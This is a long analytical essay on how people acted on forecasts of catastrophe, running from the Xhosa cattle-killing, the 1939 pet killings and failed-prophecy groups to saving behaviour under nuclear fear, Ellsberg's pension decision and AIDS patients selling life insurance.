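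Colonial officials claimed that the chiefs had planned the cattle-killing so that hungry men with nothing to lose would attack the colony. Gqoba answered that people preparing for war forge weapons and strengthen shields, whereas the Xhosa had built houses and dug grain pits. William Philip, a clergyman whose parents had been believers, asked how a man could fight "when gnawed by hunger". In *The Late Great Plot* (1985), Peires rejects the charge despite the great mass of official documents supporting it. The documents are poor evidence because they come from the officials making the accusation, which gave the government grounds for imprisoning chiefs and taking their land.

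Many Xhosa say that Grey tricked their ancestors into destroying themselves. An opinion piece in Daily Maverick (2025), a South African news outlet, presents the cattle disease as part of a new strategy of conquest that came with him. But the disease, lungsickness, arrived in 1853, and Grey did not arrive until late 1854. The idea of killing cattle also predated his arrival. Nearly forty years earlier, a prophet named Nxele had told the Xhosa to slaughter their red cattle and destroy their corn, and had promised that the ancestors would rise. By Gqoba's account, Nongqawuse said that Grey was Satan, which an agent of his would have been unlikely to say.

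Grey did make use of the famine. Henry Labouchere, the minister responsible for the colonies, defended him in the House of Commons on December 11, 1857. Labouchere said, according to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, that Grey had supplied seed, as well as rations so that people could travel to the colony and find work as farm laborers. Even in this friendly account, much of the relief depended on leaving home to work for colonists. According to Bouch in *The Mfengu revisited*, Lewis sees the loss of food as decisive because it left the Xhosa no choice but to work in the colony and accept its administrators and taxes. Peires is harsher in *The Dead Will Arise*, and accuses Grey of obstructing private charity so that hunger would push people into labor contracts.

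Peires argues that lungsickness gave the Xhosa, already desperate after defeat, the idea of killing their cattle, and that Xhosa ideas about sacrifice and Christian teaching about resurrection made it believable. The geography supports his claim about the disease. People in infected districts killed their cattle first, and the one chiefdom that refused entirely, under a chief named Anta, never had lungsickness in its herds. Another chief, Feni, opposed the movement for a year and began slaughtering only when his cattle fell ill in April 1857, after nearly all the promised dates had passed. But the Mfengu, African allies of the colony, lost 90% or more of some herds, and almost all of them refused to kill the rest. The disease made people think they had less to lose by obeying the prophets, but they also needed a reason to trust them.

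Peires looks to wealth and social attitudes to explain the difference. He argues that most of those who refused had prospered by trading with the colony, and he supports this with the Xhosa word for them, *amagogotya*, which he says people usually translate as "stingy". Bradford and Qotole reply that in the nineteenth century it meant someone who would not obey a seer. That removes one support for his argument, but some evidence about individuals remains. In one chiefdom, six of the 28 second-rank councillors (21%) were unbelievers, compared with 5% to 10% of all the men, though six people is a small number.

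Bradford and Qotole also object that historians give too much weight to lungsickness, which comes up in only one sentence of the 1888 debate, and too little to Nongqawuse herself. Since the debate took place thirty years after the events, the pattern of infection seems to be better evidence on the disease. Peires had identified Mhlakaza, Nongqawuse's uncle and spokesman, as a former servant of an English archdeacon, which would explain how Christian ideas entered the prophecy. Davies (2007) argues in *Raising the dead* that this identification was a rumor from 1856. Even if Davies is right, Christian ideas could have entered the prophecy in other ways, because missionaries had been preaching resurrection to the Xhosa for forty years.

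Lewis suspects that Sarhili also had political aims. He cites reports that the king kept large herds in reserve, including two of more than a thousand animals each, and was thinking of moving his people north to new land near the Sotho. Maclean received several of these reports from informants while he was looking for proof of a conspiracy, so they should be treated with caution. If they are right, Sarhili kept cattle in case the prophecy failed, while denying that protection to the people whose cattle he seized.

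### The pets of September 1939

Britain declared war on Germany on September 3, 1939, and many people expected bombers over London within days. In the first week, owners queued at veterinary surgeries and animal charities to have their cats and dogs killed. The historian Hilda Kean estimates in *The Great Cat and Dog Massacre* (2017) that about 400,000 were killed in London alone, roughly a quarter of the city's cats and dogs. Clare Campbell's *Bonzo's War* (2013) gives 750,000 for the whole country, but nobody kept a complete record.

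An official committee on animals in air raids had advised owners to take their pets to the country, and said that if they could find nobody to care for the animals, it was kindest to have them destroyed. Kean stresses that the government never ordered the killing and that the main animal charities opposed it. She describes the killing as one of the things households did when war came, along with sending the children away and putting up blackout curtains.

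The forecast was largely right. Heavy bombing of London began on September 7, 1940, a year later than people had feared, and raids killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the war. But most of the killing of pets was needless. An owner deciding whether to kill a dog had to estimate the chance that this dog would die in pain or starve, which was far smaller than the chance that London would be bombed. The raids killed about 30,000 of London's more than eight million people, or fewer than one in 250. Even if pets faced ten times that risk because public shelters did not admit them, about 96% would have survived.

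Owners in 1939 could not have known those numbers, and government planners had forecast much worse, estimating that bombing might kill 600,000 people in the first two months. Yet even if all those deaths had occurred in London, about thirteen in fourteen Londoners would have survived. Owners also feared poison gas, and some were about to join the army or leave the city. Killing an animal was easier to justify when its owner could find nobody to take it. Most other owners could have waited, because they could still have had the animal put down a month later.

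### A wrong forecast and a wrong response

One way to tell a wrong forecast from a wrong response is to ask whether the act would have been a good one if the forecast had come true. If the dead had been about to bring new herds to people who killed their old ones, killing the old herds would have been sensible. The believers were wrong about the forecast, and about how sure of it they needed to be before they gave up their food. The pet owners forecast the bombing correctly but chose a poor response to it. More evidence that the bombers were coming would not have corrected their mistake, and might have led more people to make it.

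Xhosa herders had also correctly forecast that lungsickness would kill a great many cattle. The best response anyone had found was to keep herds apart. Chief Sandile's people burned the grass around their district and let in no cattle from outside, and the disease seems to have reached them late. Few of them killed their cattle before the first date passed.

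## How sincere the belief was and what followed when the date passed

Xhosa families killed their cattle under pressure from chiefs and angry neighbors, so the size of the slaughter does not show how sure each family was that the dead would rise. The choices that Harold Camping's followers made privately in a May 2011 study by Augenblick and colleagues are better evidence of what people believed.

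Camping taught that money would be worthless after May 21. Believers would be in heaven, and everyone else would face five months of horror until God destroyed the world on October 21. Someone who fully accepted this should prefer $5 now to any sum payable in June.

On two Sundays that month, the researchers recruited people leaving a Bible class that Camping led in Alameda, California. They also recruited people at a Seventh-day Adventist church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return, but their church refuses to set dates, and very few of those who took part believed the May 21 prediction. The researchers used their answers to estimate how similar people value a delayed payment when they expect to be around to spend it. After excluding four people who had broken the rules or did not belong to the group, the researchers had 23 Family Radio followers and 29 Adventists.

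Each person looked at a picture of fifty balls marked with sums from $1 to $500, and circled every sum they would rather have in four weeks than $5 that day. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choices would count. If the choices counted, someone drew a ball from a bag. A person who had circled that sum got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and a person who had not circled it got a check for $5 at once. Nobody could gain by exaggerating, because leaving a sum uncircled only meant missing it if it was drawn, and did not lead to a better offer.

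Half of the Adventists would give up $5 now for $7 or less in four weeks. All but one of the Family Radio followers required at least $500 to wait, and nearly all of them preferred the $5 to any later payment offered. The one exception would have waited for $200.

### From $500 to 98.6%

These sums imply a probability. Let p be the chance a person gives to the Rapture, V the smallest later payment that person would accept, and δ (delta) the value today of a dollar that is certain to arrive in four weeks. The later payment is only useful if the world goes on, so a person who is just willing to wait has

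5 = δ(1 − p)V, and therefore p = 1 − 5/(δV).

For the Adventists, p, the believed chance that the prophecy would come true, was close to zero. Their median V, the smallest later payment they would accept instead of $5 now, was $7, so their discount factor δ was 5/7, or about 0.71. If the Family Radio followers were equally patient, a V of $500 gives p = 1 − 5/(0.714 × 500), or 98.6%. On the same assumption, even the follower who would have accepted $200 put the chance at about 96.5%.

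Followers' confidence was probably higher than 98.6%, because most would have refused more than $500 if the researchers had offered it. A believer who had spent all their savings before May 21 would badly need $500 if the world went on, so turning it down took more confidence than the simple formula implies.

Someone this confident would pass even the 94% threshold for giving up a $300,000 house. The result also counts against Levy's suspicion that people who say the end is near rarely mean it, at least for those who went to hear Camping in person a week or two before the date.

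On average, the Adventists put the chance that Judgment Day would come in their lifetimes at about 40%. Spread over forty years, that is a chance of about 1.3% a year, or roughly one in a thousand for any given month, which hardly affects the value of a check dated four weeks ahead.

### Raising the price of belief

Augenblick and colleagues also asked whether people would give up a belief if they stood to lose more by holding it. They suggest that religious belief is partly a choice. A person who thinks God saves only those who believe completely has a reason to become certain, but acting on the belief will harm them if it is false. In their model, people who initially think the prophecy fairly likely choose complete belief, and everyone else keeps their original opinion. Participants' stated beliefs roughly matched this, since very few in either group gave a probability between the extremes.

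A higher price should lead some of the less convinced believers to stop acting on the belief. The researchers therefore varied the price by giving some participants a 50% chance that their choices would count (one coin landing heads) and others a chance of about 6% (four heads in a row). If the choices counted, someone willing to accept any sum above $5 would receive $79 on average. Insisting on $5 therefore cost an average of about $37 in the first group and less than $5 in the second. The Family Radio followers demanded about the same sums in both groups.

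With 23 people divided between two conditions, the researchers could have detected only a large difference. Ethics rules also kept them from offering amounts that might have seemed coercive, and $37 is little to give up if salvation may be at stake. A follower with some doubts might have refused a post-dated check because accepting it, even in private, felt like betting against God.

The sample has other weaknesses. About half of the people approached declined after reading the consent form. Some thought the draw looked like gambling, or that taking part was work on the Sabbath, so the strictest members may be missing. But people who attended Camping's own class were probably more committed than his average listener. The experiment is good evidence that some of his followers were sincere and almost certain, but it doesn't show what share of his audience they made up.

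The researchers learned less about what happened after the date passed. They had promised participants anonymity and could not contact them again, so they studied 1,538 messages posted on an online forum for believers in the month before and the month after the date. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun in the Pacific, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay proposing midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time. New proposals followed until Camping announced on May 23 that a spiritual judgment had taken place. The messages show how some believers tried to rescue the prediction, but they may miss followers who gave up on May 22 and had little reason to post.

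### The flood of December 1954

Festinger, Riecken and Schachter made the best-known claim about what believers do when the predicted date passes. Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would collect her followers first. Her most important supporters were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University's student health center, and his wife Lillian.

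No saucers came, and early on the 21st Martin announced a new message, saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. The group had been turning reporters away, but now its members telephoned the newspapers themselves. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), the three psychologists argued that the failure had made committed believers more convinced and keener to recruit, because winning converts would help reassure them that they had been right. They expected this only when believers held the belief deeply, had acted on it in ways that were hard to undo, and had one another's support, and when the prediction was specific and clearly failed.

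Festinger used the case as an example of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with what they have done. He and his colleagues also applied the idea to the Millerites and the followers of Sabbatai Zevi.

The psychologists' argument depends on the group having recruited little before the date and vigorously afterwards, and Kelly disputes both claims. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of the more than fifty recipients of Laughead's flood announcement had published it, but the magazine *Roundhouse* printed it in September 1954. The group was also planning a book of Martin's teachings. Martin said she had been receiving instructions from space since April to spread the news, and the researchers' own notes describe her followers pressing a group of teenage boys to accept that they were among the elect.

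The psychologists also described similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin and a friend spent more than an hour explaining the prophecy to a man who had come to sell cemetery plots, and the psychologists placed this in a period of little recruiting. On December 18, after the saucers had failed to arrive the first time they were expected, Martin talked to an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the psychologists presented this as an example of vigorous recruiting.

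A worse problem is that Riecken, one of the researchers, prompted two of the main pieces of evidence for the theory on the night itself, Laughead's speech about keeping faith and Martin's message that the flood had been called off. Martin's first explanation for the saucers' absence satisfied nobody, and Riecken, whom the group revered as "Brother Henry", mocked it and walked out. Laughead followed him and gave the speech. Riecken then came back in, declared that his doubts had gone, and thanked Laughead. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing the message. According to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's work, researchers and paid observers made up a third of the group.

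The enthusiasm was also brief. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no leadership or recruiting. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She went on teaching for decades as Sister Thedra, and Kelly reports that 24 volumes of her collected messages contain no defense of the 1954 prediction.

### How much Kelly's study overturns

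Kelly concludes that belief in the group died. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was too narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the failure. He accepted that the study had ethical problems but did not think they undermined the idea of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly does.

Kelly's evidence about the Laugheads is weaker than his evidence about Martin. He found no record that either Laughead recanted. He infers that they gave up the prophecy from the fact that they stopped promoting it, but they may have kept quiet because it embarrassed them. Kelly argues that continued belief in UFOs is not enough to count as persistence, since Festinger and his colleagues did not expect disappointed Millerites to give up Christianity.

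That is a fair test of Festinger's theory, but the wider belief mattered more for the Laugheads' own lives. They had given up one date but still acted on such predictions. In May 1955 they waited with their eldest daughter for another saucer, which a different psychic had promised.

Psychologists have defended the theory in another way. QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column that Cindy Harmon-Jones co-wrote in reply to a critical New Yorker article, points out that the theory never said beliefs always grow stronger after a failure, or stay stronger forever. The theory also rests on thousands of experiments besides this one case. In one experiment, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed in his divinity more strongly. The theory may well survive Kelly's criticism, but a laboratory session is weak evidence of whether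 somebody will still believe a failed prophecy a year later. We need evidence from groups that met the five conditions and that researchers disturbed less.

### Two groups in fallout shelters

In 1962 the psychologists Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden published a study of Pentecostals who had gone underground to survive a nuclear attack they expected. *When the Bombs Drop* (Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins, 1983) summarizes their findings. Of 135 believers who entered the shelters, 103 stayed for 42 days, until their prophet told them to come out. They said God had been testing their faith and using them to warn the world. They still thought war was close, but they made no effort to recruit anyone, although they had many opportunities.

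Hardyck and Braden suggested that people who already support each other strongly need converts less, and that ridicule from outsiders increases the need. The press had mostly treated the Pentecostals fairly, whereas Martin's group had been mocked. Balch and colleagues doubt the interviews, which took place only after the believers had come out from underground, because members of unusual religions often hide their real feelings from strangers. But about three-quarters of the group stayed underground for six weeks, long after the attack should have come, which is harder to fake than an interview answer.

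Balch's team had a rare chance to watch such a group before, during and after its predicted date. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had broken away from the Baha'i Faith. While in prison for molesting a fifteen-year-old patient, he had come to believe he was a figure foretold in the Bible. He predicted that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on April 29, 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Some had moved almost 2,000 miles to be near him, and many had run up shelter bills they later had trouble paying.

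The researchers waited with believers in three shelters. In the largest, the predicted time of 5:55 passed almost without comment. At about 8:30 a large group went out to a restaurant, where nobody mentioned the bombs, and by midnight about two-thirds of the people had left the shelter. Jensen moved the date to May 7 and then to May 22 or 23, but few took May 7 seriously and, as far as the researchers could tell, nobody believed the last prediction.

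The sect met all five of Festinger's conditions and had recruited actively for years, but its members almost stopped recruiting after the date passed. When Jensen urged them to teach as they never had before and brought a box of his books for them to hand out, nobody took any. Attendance at the sect's feasts fell from about 80 on April 28 to 36 on May 16 and 11 on September 27.

The drop in attendance overstates the loss of belief. Some of the original 80 were curious friends and relatives, and others stayed away because of quarrels or exhaustion. Six months after the date, the researchers found only four people in Missoula who had rejected Jensen. Elsewhere nearly everyone had rejected him, including the whole Arkansas group, though the evidence for this comes from just eight interviews.

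Balch and colleagues attribute the difference between the two shelter groups to what happened during the first hours. The Pentecostals' shelters had strong leaders and an intercom, so an explanation could reach everyone quickly. Jensen had made no plan for staying in touch, and his followers did not meet as a group for more than two weeks. This account is plausible and fits the losses in distant states, but it rests on a comparison of very few groups.

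Their observations also cast doubt on nearly every other account of failed dates. Within days, people who had seemed entirely convinced said they had always been skeptical. Some took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them. A researcher who arrived in June could have concluded that most of the sect had never believed in the April 29 date.

### Fifteen more years of dates

*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) follows twenty predictions that Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, made between 1979 and 1995. One was that Halley's comet would break up and pelt the earth in 1986. Members talked about it eagerly, but they had dismantled their shelters and did not build new ones. The night before the predicted date, they held a potluck dinner at which nobody mentioned the comet, and in the morning they went to work.

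Most of Chase's eighteen predictions in the 1990s concerned the nuclear destruction of New York. Twice, after Chase forecast earthquakes, some members packed their belongings and camped in parks or backyards. Otherwise, members did very little to prepare. One of Jensen's firmest supporters told newcomers "not to lay any stock in the predictions". The leaders remained enthusiastic, and Chase claimed a perfect record even after another run of failures.

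Most of those who stayed kept their faith in Jensen but stopped spending money to prepare for his predicted dates, apparently because of one expensive failure. Their professed beliefs might have seemed little changed, since the sect's language was as apocalyptic as ever. But the change made a large difference to their finances, because a failed date costs almost nothing to people who haven't prepared for it.

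### Do groups usually survive?

In 1985 J. Gordon Melton, a scholar of new religions, wrote that within religious groups "prophecy seldom fails", and that times of testing tend to make the groups stronger. Lorne Dawson reviewed the evidence in 1999 and thought Festinger had overemphasized recruiting, but agreed that many groups survive. The Journalist's Resource, which summarizes academic research, mentions a 2001 study of Lubavitch, a Hasidic Jewish movement with messianic hopes, whose members used reasoned argument to keep their faith after a failed prophecy.

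Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that groups usually collapse after a failed prophecy and that survivorship bias has hidden this. Suppose a hundred groups set dates and eighty collapse within a year. If scholars study fifteen of the twenty survivors but only five of the eighty that collapsed, three-quarters of the groups they study will have survived, although only a fifth of all the groups did.

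Kelly says the published cases, even taken as they stand, do not support Melton and Dawson. Both listed Martin's group as a survivor. Of five cases Melton used, two groups fell apart immediately, one lost a great many members, and nobody can verify what happened to another. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor although his own source said it no longer existed.

These corrections are damaging, but they do not show that the failed dates caused the groups to break up. Kelly himself cites a historian of UFO clubs who found that many lasted only a few months, usually with no prophecy involved. Martin's group might have broken up by the summer anyway. To measure the effect of a failed date, researchers would have to compare groups that set a date with similar groups that did not.

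The answer also depends on what counts as surviving. Jensen's sect lost its Arkansas and Wyoming branches and had fewer than 90 members in 1994, but it later found followers in Minnesota and Wisconsin and outlived Jensen, who died in 1996. Melton could count the sect as having survived, even though a believer in Arkansas would remember the collapse of the branch there.

Kelly finds that groups that take their date from a widely accepted source, such as the Bible, do better than groups that rely on a leader's private revelations or claims to divinity. This may help predict which groups last. The difference makes sense because people who misread the Book of Daniel can still trust the book, while a failed message from space discredits the group's only source. The pattern also fits the Millerites, some of whom founded lasting churches. Balch and colleagues noticed something similar in Missoula,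 where members could fall back on a century of Baha'i teaching.

### What became of the believers

Michigan State dismissed Charles Laughead for promoting his beliefs to students, later rehired him, and dismissed him again in December 1954, before the flood was due. His sister worried that he and his wife were neglecting their children, and a psychologist visited the house, where one of Festinger's paid observers was helping to look after the children. University officials who knew about the study told the psychologist to drop the case. After the date passed, a court took custody of the youngest daughter because of claims that Laughead was insane. The couple sold their home in Michigan.

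Laughead lost his job because he kept trying to convert people, and his relatives acted because of what he believed. None of this resulted from preparing for a flood. On the night the saucers failed to arrive, he told Riecken, "I've cut every bridge," and added that he could not afford to doubt. By then, admitting a mistake would have gained him little in his old life, which may be why he and Lillian stayed among believers in flying saucers and later traveled to Latin America with Martin to study messages from space.

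Martin left the Chicago area when she faced commitment to a mental hospital, and some of her followers gave her money for travel and living expenses. In California she found new students, most of whom seem to have known nothing about the events of 1954. What happened to most of the other members is unknown, partly because the psychologists used false names for them.

Jensen's followers had less to lose than Laughead. Nearly all were in their twenties, most had working-class jobs, and hardly any owned a home. Several left Missoula after April 29, saying they needed work, though often they also wanted to get away from the quarreling. Balch and colleagues heard about more family problems in the weeks after the date but give no figures for separations or for how long people took to pay off their shelters.

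Even the team's sixteen years of research produced better evidence about the sect than about the people who left it. For the 1997 study, the team conducted 47 formal interviews with members but spoke to only about nine former members, three of whom had held high rank. Someone who quit in the summer of 1980 and spent years in debt would probably not appear in the study.

To learn whether acting on a forecast did lasting damage, researchers would need to record the work, savings and marriages of believers and of similar people who did not believe the forecast, then return to both groups years after the date. The economists in Alameda studied believers and a comparison group before the date, but the forms carried no names, and Camping's followers do not seem to have met in public again after May 21.

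## Saving less because the future looks short

A follower of Harold Camping who turned down $500 payable in June 2011 expected to have no use for money by then. People who fear a nuclear war or a fatal illness usually have no date in mind and are much less certain, but they may still see little reason to save for an old age they doubt they will reach.

Expecting a transformation is a reason to save less for retirement only if the money would be useless to the saver afterward. People who think they will probably die before retiring have a shorter planning horizon, meaning fewer years to plan for, so they have reason to spend more now. The same is true of people who expect money to lose its value or everything they need to become free. But people who expect to live through hard times, such as losing their job in five years, have reason to save more.

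### How much less to save

Economists often assume that the satisfaction people get from spending grows with its logarithm. An extra dollar is then worth half as much to someone who already spends twice as much. Let β (beta) be the weight a person gives to next year's satisfaction compared with this year's, r the return on savings after inflation, and h the annual hazard. If this year's spending is c₁, one more dollar of it adds 1/c₁ to satisfaction. If the person saves the dollar, it becomes 1 + r dollars, each of which adds 1/c₂ next year. That satisfaction counts only β as much, and the person has only a 1 − h chance of enjoying it. Under the best plan, moving a dollar from one year to the next gains nothing, so

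1/c₁ = β(1 − h)(1 + r)/c₂, and therefore c₂/c₁ = β(1 − h)(1 + r).

If β = 0.97 and r = 5%, the ratio is 1.0185 with no hazard, so spending should rise by about 2% a year. A hazard of 7% a year, which means about an even chance of the end within ten years, lowers the ratio to 0.947, so spending should fall by about 5% a year.

Even with the hazard, the best plan is far from spending everything. Suppose someone lives on savings alone and would otherwise live for a very long time. Under the same assumptions, the best share to spend each year is 1 − β(1 − h), which is 3% without the hazard and about 10% with it. With $1 million, they would spend $98,000 in the first year instead of $30,000. If nothing had happened after ten years, they would have about $581,000 left.

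Young workers have a stronger reason to stop saving, because most of their wealth is wages they have not yet earned. One example is a 30-year-old on a steady wage who would otherwise live to 90 and plans to retire at 67 on savings alone. With no hazard, this person should save more than a third of their pay from the start. If the hazard stayed at 7% a year for good, they would have about a 7% chance of reaching 67, and the best plan (assuming they cannot borrow) would be to spend every paycheck until age 54.

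However, few forecasts imply that the danger will last forever, and someone who had seen 24 years pass without the event should have lowered their estimate long before. If the 7% hazard lasts ten years and then disappears, the same worker should spend everything for only about three years, then start saving, and by 40 should again be saving about a third of their pay. How much to save therefore depends heavily on how long the danger lasts, which people who say they have stopped saving seldom specify.

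### The price of ten years without saving

Suppose someone skips saving $6,000 a year from age 30 to 40, and the expected transformation doesn't happen. At a 5% return after inflation, the money would have grown to about $75,000 by age 40 and $282,000 by 67. At 3%, it would have reached about $153,000 by 67.

The real loss is less than $282,000, because the person got to spend the $60,000. They can also catch up by saving about $5,150 a year more than planned between ages 40 and 67, so a few years of not saving are much easier to recover from than losing a house. Missed employer contributions are harder to replace. If the employer would have matched every dollar saved, the shortfall at 67 doubles to about $564,000, and the worker has to make up all of it.

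Someone who borrows because they expect the end is worse off. They reach 40 with no savings and with debts that have been growing, usually at a higher interest rate than savings earn.

### Saving under the threat of nuclear war

At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans put the chance of a world war in the next ten years at 50% or higher, according to Gallup polls cited in *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992). Taken literally, those answers mean that half the country saw a risk of about 7% a year or more. If these people had followed the saving rule and thought such a war would kill them, the effect on national saving would have been huge.

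The economist Joel Slemrod had begun looking for such an effect a little earlier. His paper *Post-War Capital Accumulation and the Threat of Nuclear War* (1982) compared the US private saving rate from 1948 to 1979 with the Doomsday Clock. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moves the clock's hands closer to midnight when its advisers think nuclear war has become more likely. After allowing for income, wealth and unemployment, Slemrod estimated that moving the clock from its safest setting in those years (twelve minutes to midnight) to its most dangerous (two minutes) lowered the saving rate by 1.7 percentage points, about a sixth of the average rate of 10.2%.

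Slemrod used a simple model to check whether an effect of that size was plausible. He varied the perceived chance of nuclear war within thirty years by 5 to 20 percentage points. Saving changed by 0.4 to 6.2 points, depending on the size of that variation and on how willing people are to shift spending between periods. His estimate falls within that range, but the range is so wide that almost any estimate would.

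The Doomsday Clock is a crude measure of public fear because it records the opinion of a few experts. It moved only eight times in the 32 years studied, so Slemrod had far fewer independent comparisons than the number of years suggests. Americans also saved no more in the 1970s than in the 1950s, even though the clock stood further from midnight in the 1970s.

Slemrod answered that a war in the 1970s would have killed more people, and he built a second index that also counted Soviet missiles and bombers. But the Soviet arsenal grew greatly over the period, so this index could reflect the effect of anything else that grew with it. The two measures also give different estimates of how much saving fell. When the clock moved from nine minutes before midnight to four between 1979 and 1981, the clock alone implied a fall of about 0.8 points, while the index with weapons implied 3.9. *Saving and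 the Fear of Nuclear War* (Slemrod, 1986) added a measure of press coverage and found a similar link, but Slemrod still did not consider the evidence conclusive.

He then looked for the same pattern across countries. Gallup had asked people around the world to rate the chance of a world war in the next ten years from 0 to 10. Slemrod (1988), in *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, compared the answers with net private saving from 1981 to 1984 in twenty countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. He allowed for income growth, the age of the population, public pensions, and how many older men still worked. The saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10 percentage points more of those surveyed thought the chance of war was at least even. The journal version, Slemrod (1990), dropped one country and gave the same figure.

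The United States and Japan fit the pattern well. In the United States, 54.5% of people thought a world war at least as likely as not, and the saving rate was 9.6%. In Japan, the figures were 38% and 19.3%. But Swedes were less afraid than the Japanese and saved only 9.5%, and Britain, Norway and Finland also combined fairly low fear with low saving. Slemrod's estimate gave more weight to countries with larger populations. When he weighted all countries equally, it fell to 2.2 points with a standard error of 2.0, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

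The 4.1-point estimate also predicts poorly. By 1989, the share of Americans who saw at least an even chance of a world war had fallen from 52% to 29%. The estimate implies that this 23-point drop should have raised the US saving rate by about nine points, but Americans' personal saving rate did not rise over those years. Other influences may have pushed it down, but they would have had to be very strong to offset a rise that large.

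Comparing individuals avoids some of these problems, since people in the same country share its pension system and economy. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys of Americans from April and October 1990. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, more likely to be drawing down their savings, and planned to save less relative to what they had. These differences remained after the researchers controlled for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. Still, a generally gloomy or disorganized person might both fear war and fail to save, and no survey can measure every such trait.

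Slemrod noted in 1988 that the political scientist Bruce Russett and Miles Lackey had found no consistent link between fear of war and total saving in several advanced countries, although they did find one among individual Americans who saved at all. Russett and colleagues later assembled a better series of polls. In *Did Americans Expectations of Nuclear-War Reduce Their Savings* (1994), they found that expecting war reduced American saving during much, but not all, of the period from 1948 to 1993.

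Fear of nuclear war probably made some Americans save a little less. The surveys of individuals are the best evidence, because they do not depend on a handful of Doomsday Clock settings or on comparing Sweden with Japan. But the effect was far smaller than the saving rule implies for people who believed they had an even chance of dying within ten years. Some of them may have expected to survive a war. Many probably told pollsters they expected a war but did not take it into account when deciding how much to save.

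### Two analysts who did not join the pension plan

Daniel Ellsberg did save less for retirement because of the forecast. In the late 1950s, years before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, he was a young analyst at RAND, a think tank that studied nuclear strategy for the US government. RAND offered its staff what he called an "extremely generous" retirement plan. In his memoir *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), Ellsberg writes that he and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, did not join it because neither thought he had a chance of collecting the money. Both were in their late twenties. Nate Soares and some others who expect AI to transform the world have made the same choice.

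Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers*, an extract from a 2017 magazine profile, repeats the pension story. Ellsberg himself gave both versions, about sixty years after the events. They fit the rest of his account of that time, in which he worked seventy-hour weeks during his first summer to help prevent the war he expected.

Ellsberg would have reached 65 about 38 years after his decision. For his chance of collecting to be below 10%, the annual risk would have had to stay at about 6% throughout. At 1% a year, he would have had about a 68% chance. RAND's analysts mainly feared a Soviet surprise attack within the next few years, while the Soviet Union was supposedly ahead in long-range missiles. That fear could justify assuming a high risk until the early 1960s, but it was a poor reason to expect the same risk in 1980.

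Even the fear about the next few years rested on false information. Ellsberg said in *Daniel Ellsberg on the creation of nuclear doomsday machines* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that the Air Force had exaggerated the Soviet threat, partly to protect its own budget. When he visited Strategic Air Command headquarters in August 1961, its commander estimated that the Soviet Union had a thousand long-range missiles. A month later Ellsberg learned that it had four, compared with forty in the United States.

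A junior analyst could hardly have known this when he turned down the pension. Although the reason for his forecast was wrong, the danger was real. John F. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. Ellsberg did not feel safer once he knew about the missiles, because he had found another reason to expect war. The more he learned about how officers controlled nuclear weapons, the more he feared that one of them might start a war without the president's order.

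Joining the plan would nonetheless have been a cheap hedge. Ellsberg had a high salary for his age, so the contributions would have had little effect on the years he thought he had left. He turned 65 in 1996. AARP (2010), an organization for older Americans, reported that he was still lecturing at 79, and NPR (2023) broadcast an old interview with him after he died at 92. Nobody has published what the missing pension cost him. He resigned from RAND shortly before the Pentagon Papers appeared and then faced a possible life in prison, so he may have had larger financial worries than the pension.

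### People with AIDS before 1996

Ellsberg's forecast depended on secret estimates that turned out to be false, but people with AIDS in the 1980s and early 1990s had much better grounds for expecting a short future. Expecting to die from an illness shortens the planning horizon in the same way as expecting a transformation, although it is not strictly a transformation forecast, because everyone else's life goes on. *Companion Animals' Roles for AIDS Survivors* reports that in the early 1980s a person who had just received an AIDS diagnosis could expect to live for less than a year. *The Changing Narratives of Death, Dying, and HIV in the United Kingdom* (Catalan, Ridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 1,700 people a year died of HIV-related causes in Britain between 1992 and 1995. Patients watched friends of their own age die, often on the same ward.

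Some people with AIDS spent what they had because they expected to die soon. One man whom Catalan and colleagues interviewed recalled being told to get ready to die. In 1996, doctors began combining several drugs, including a new class called protease inhibitors, and by 1998 annual AIDS deaths in Britain had fallen to about 500. Some of those who had spent their money survived with little to live on.

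Spending the money had not been foolish. Suppose a patient in 1990 had $40,000 and a 50% chance of dying each year. Under the saving rule, with the same β as before, the patient would spend about $21,000 in the first year and have $19,000 left. A patient who could rely on disability benefits might reasonably spend faster, since the benefits would continue after the savings ran out. The case for spending quickly was weaker for people who had HIV but were still healthy, because the infection often took about ten years to cause serious illness.

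### Selling life insurance

Many patients had life insurance policies, which became more valuable as they grew sicker. In a viatical settlement, a dying person sells their policy to an investor for cash, and the investor collects the full payout when the seller dies. *The No Futures Market* (Harper's, 1992) reprinted descriptions of patients that a company had prepared for investors. One was a 42-year-old man with AIDS, whom the company expected to live for six to nine months. An investor could buy his $190,500 policy for $165,735.

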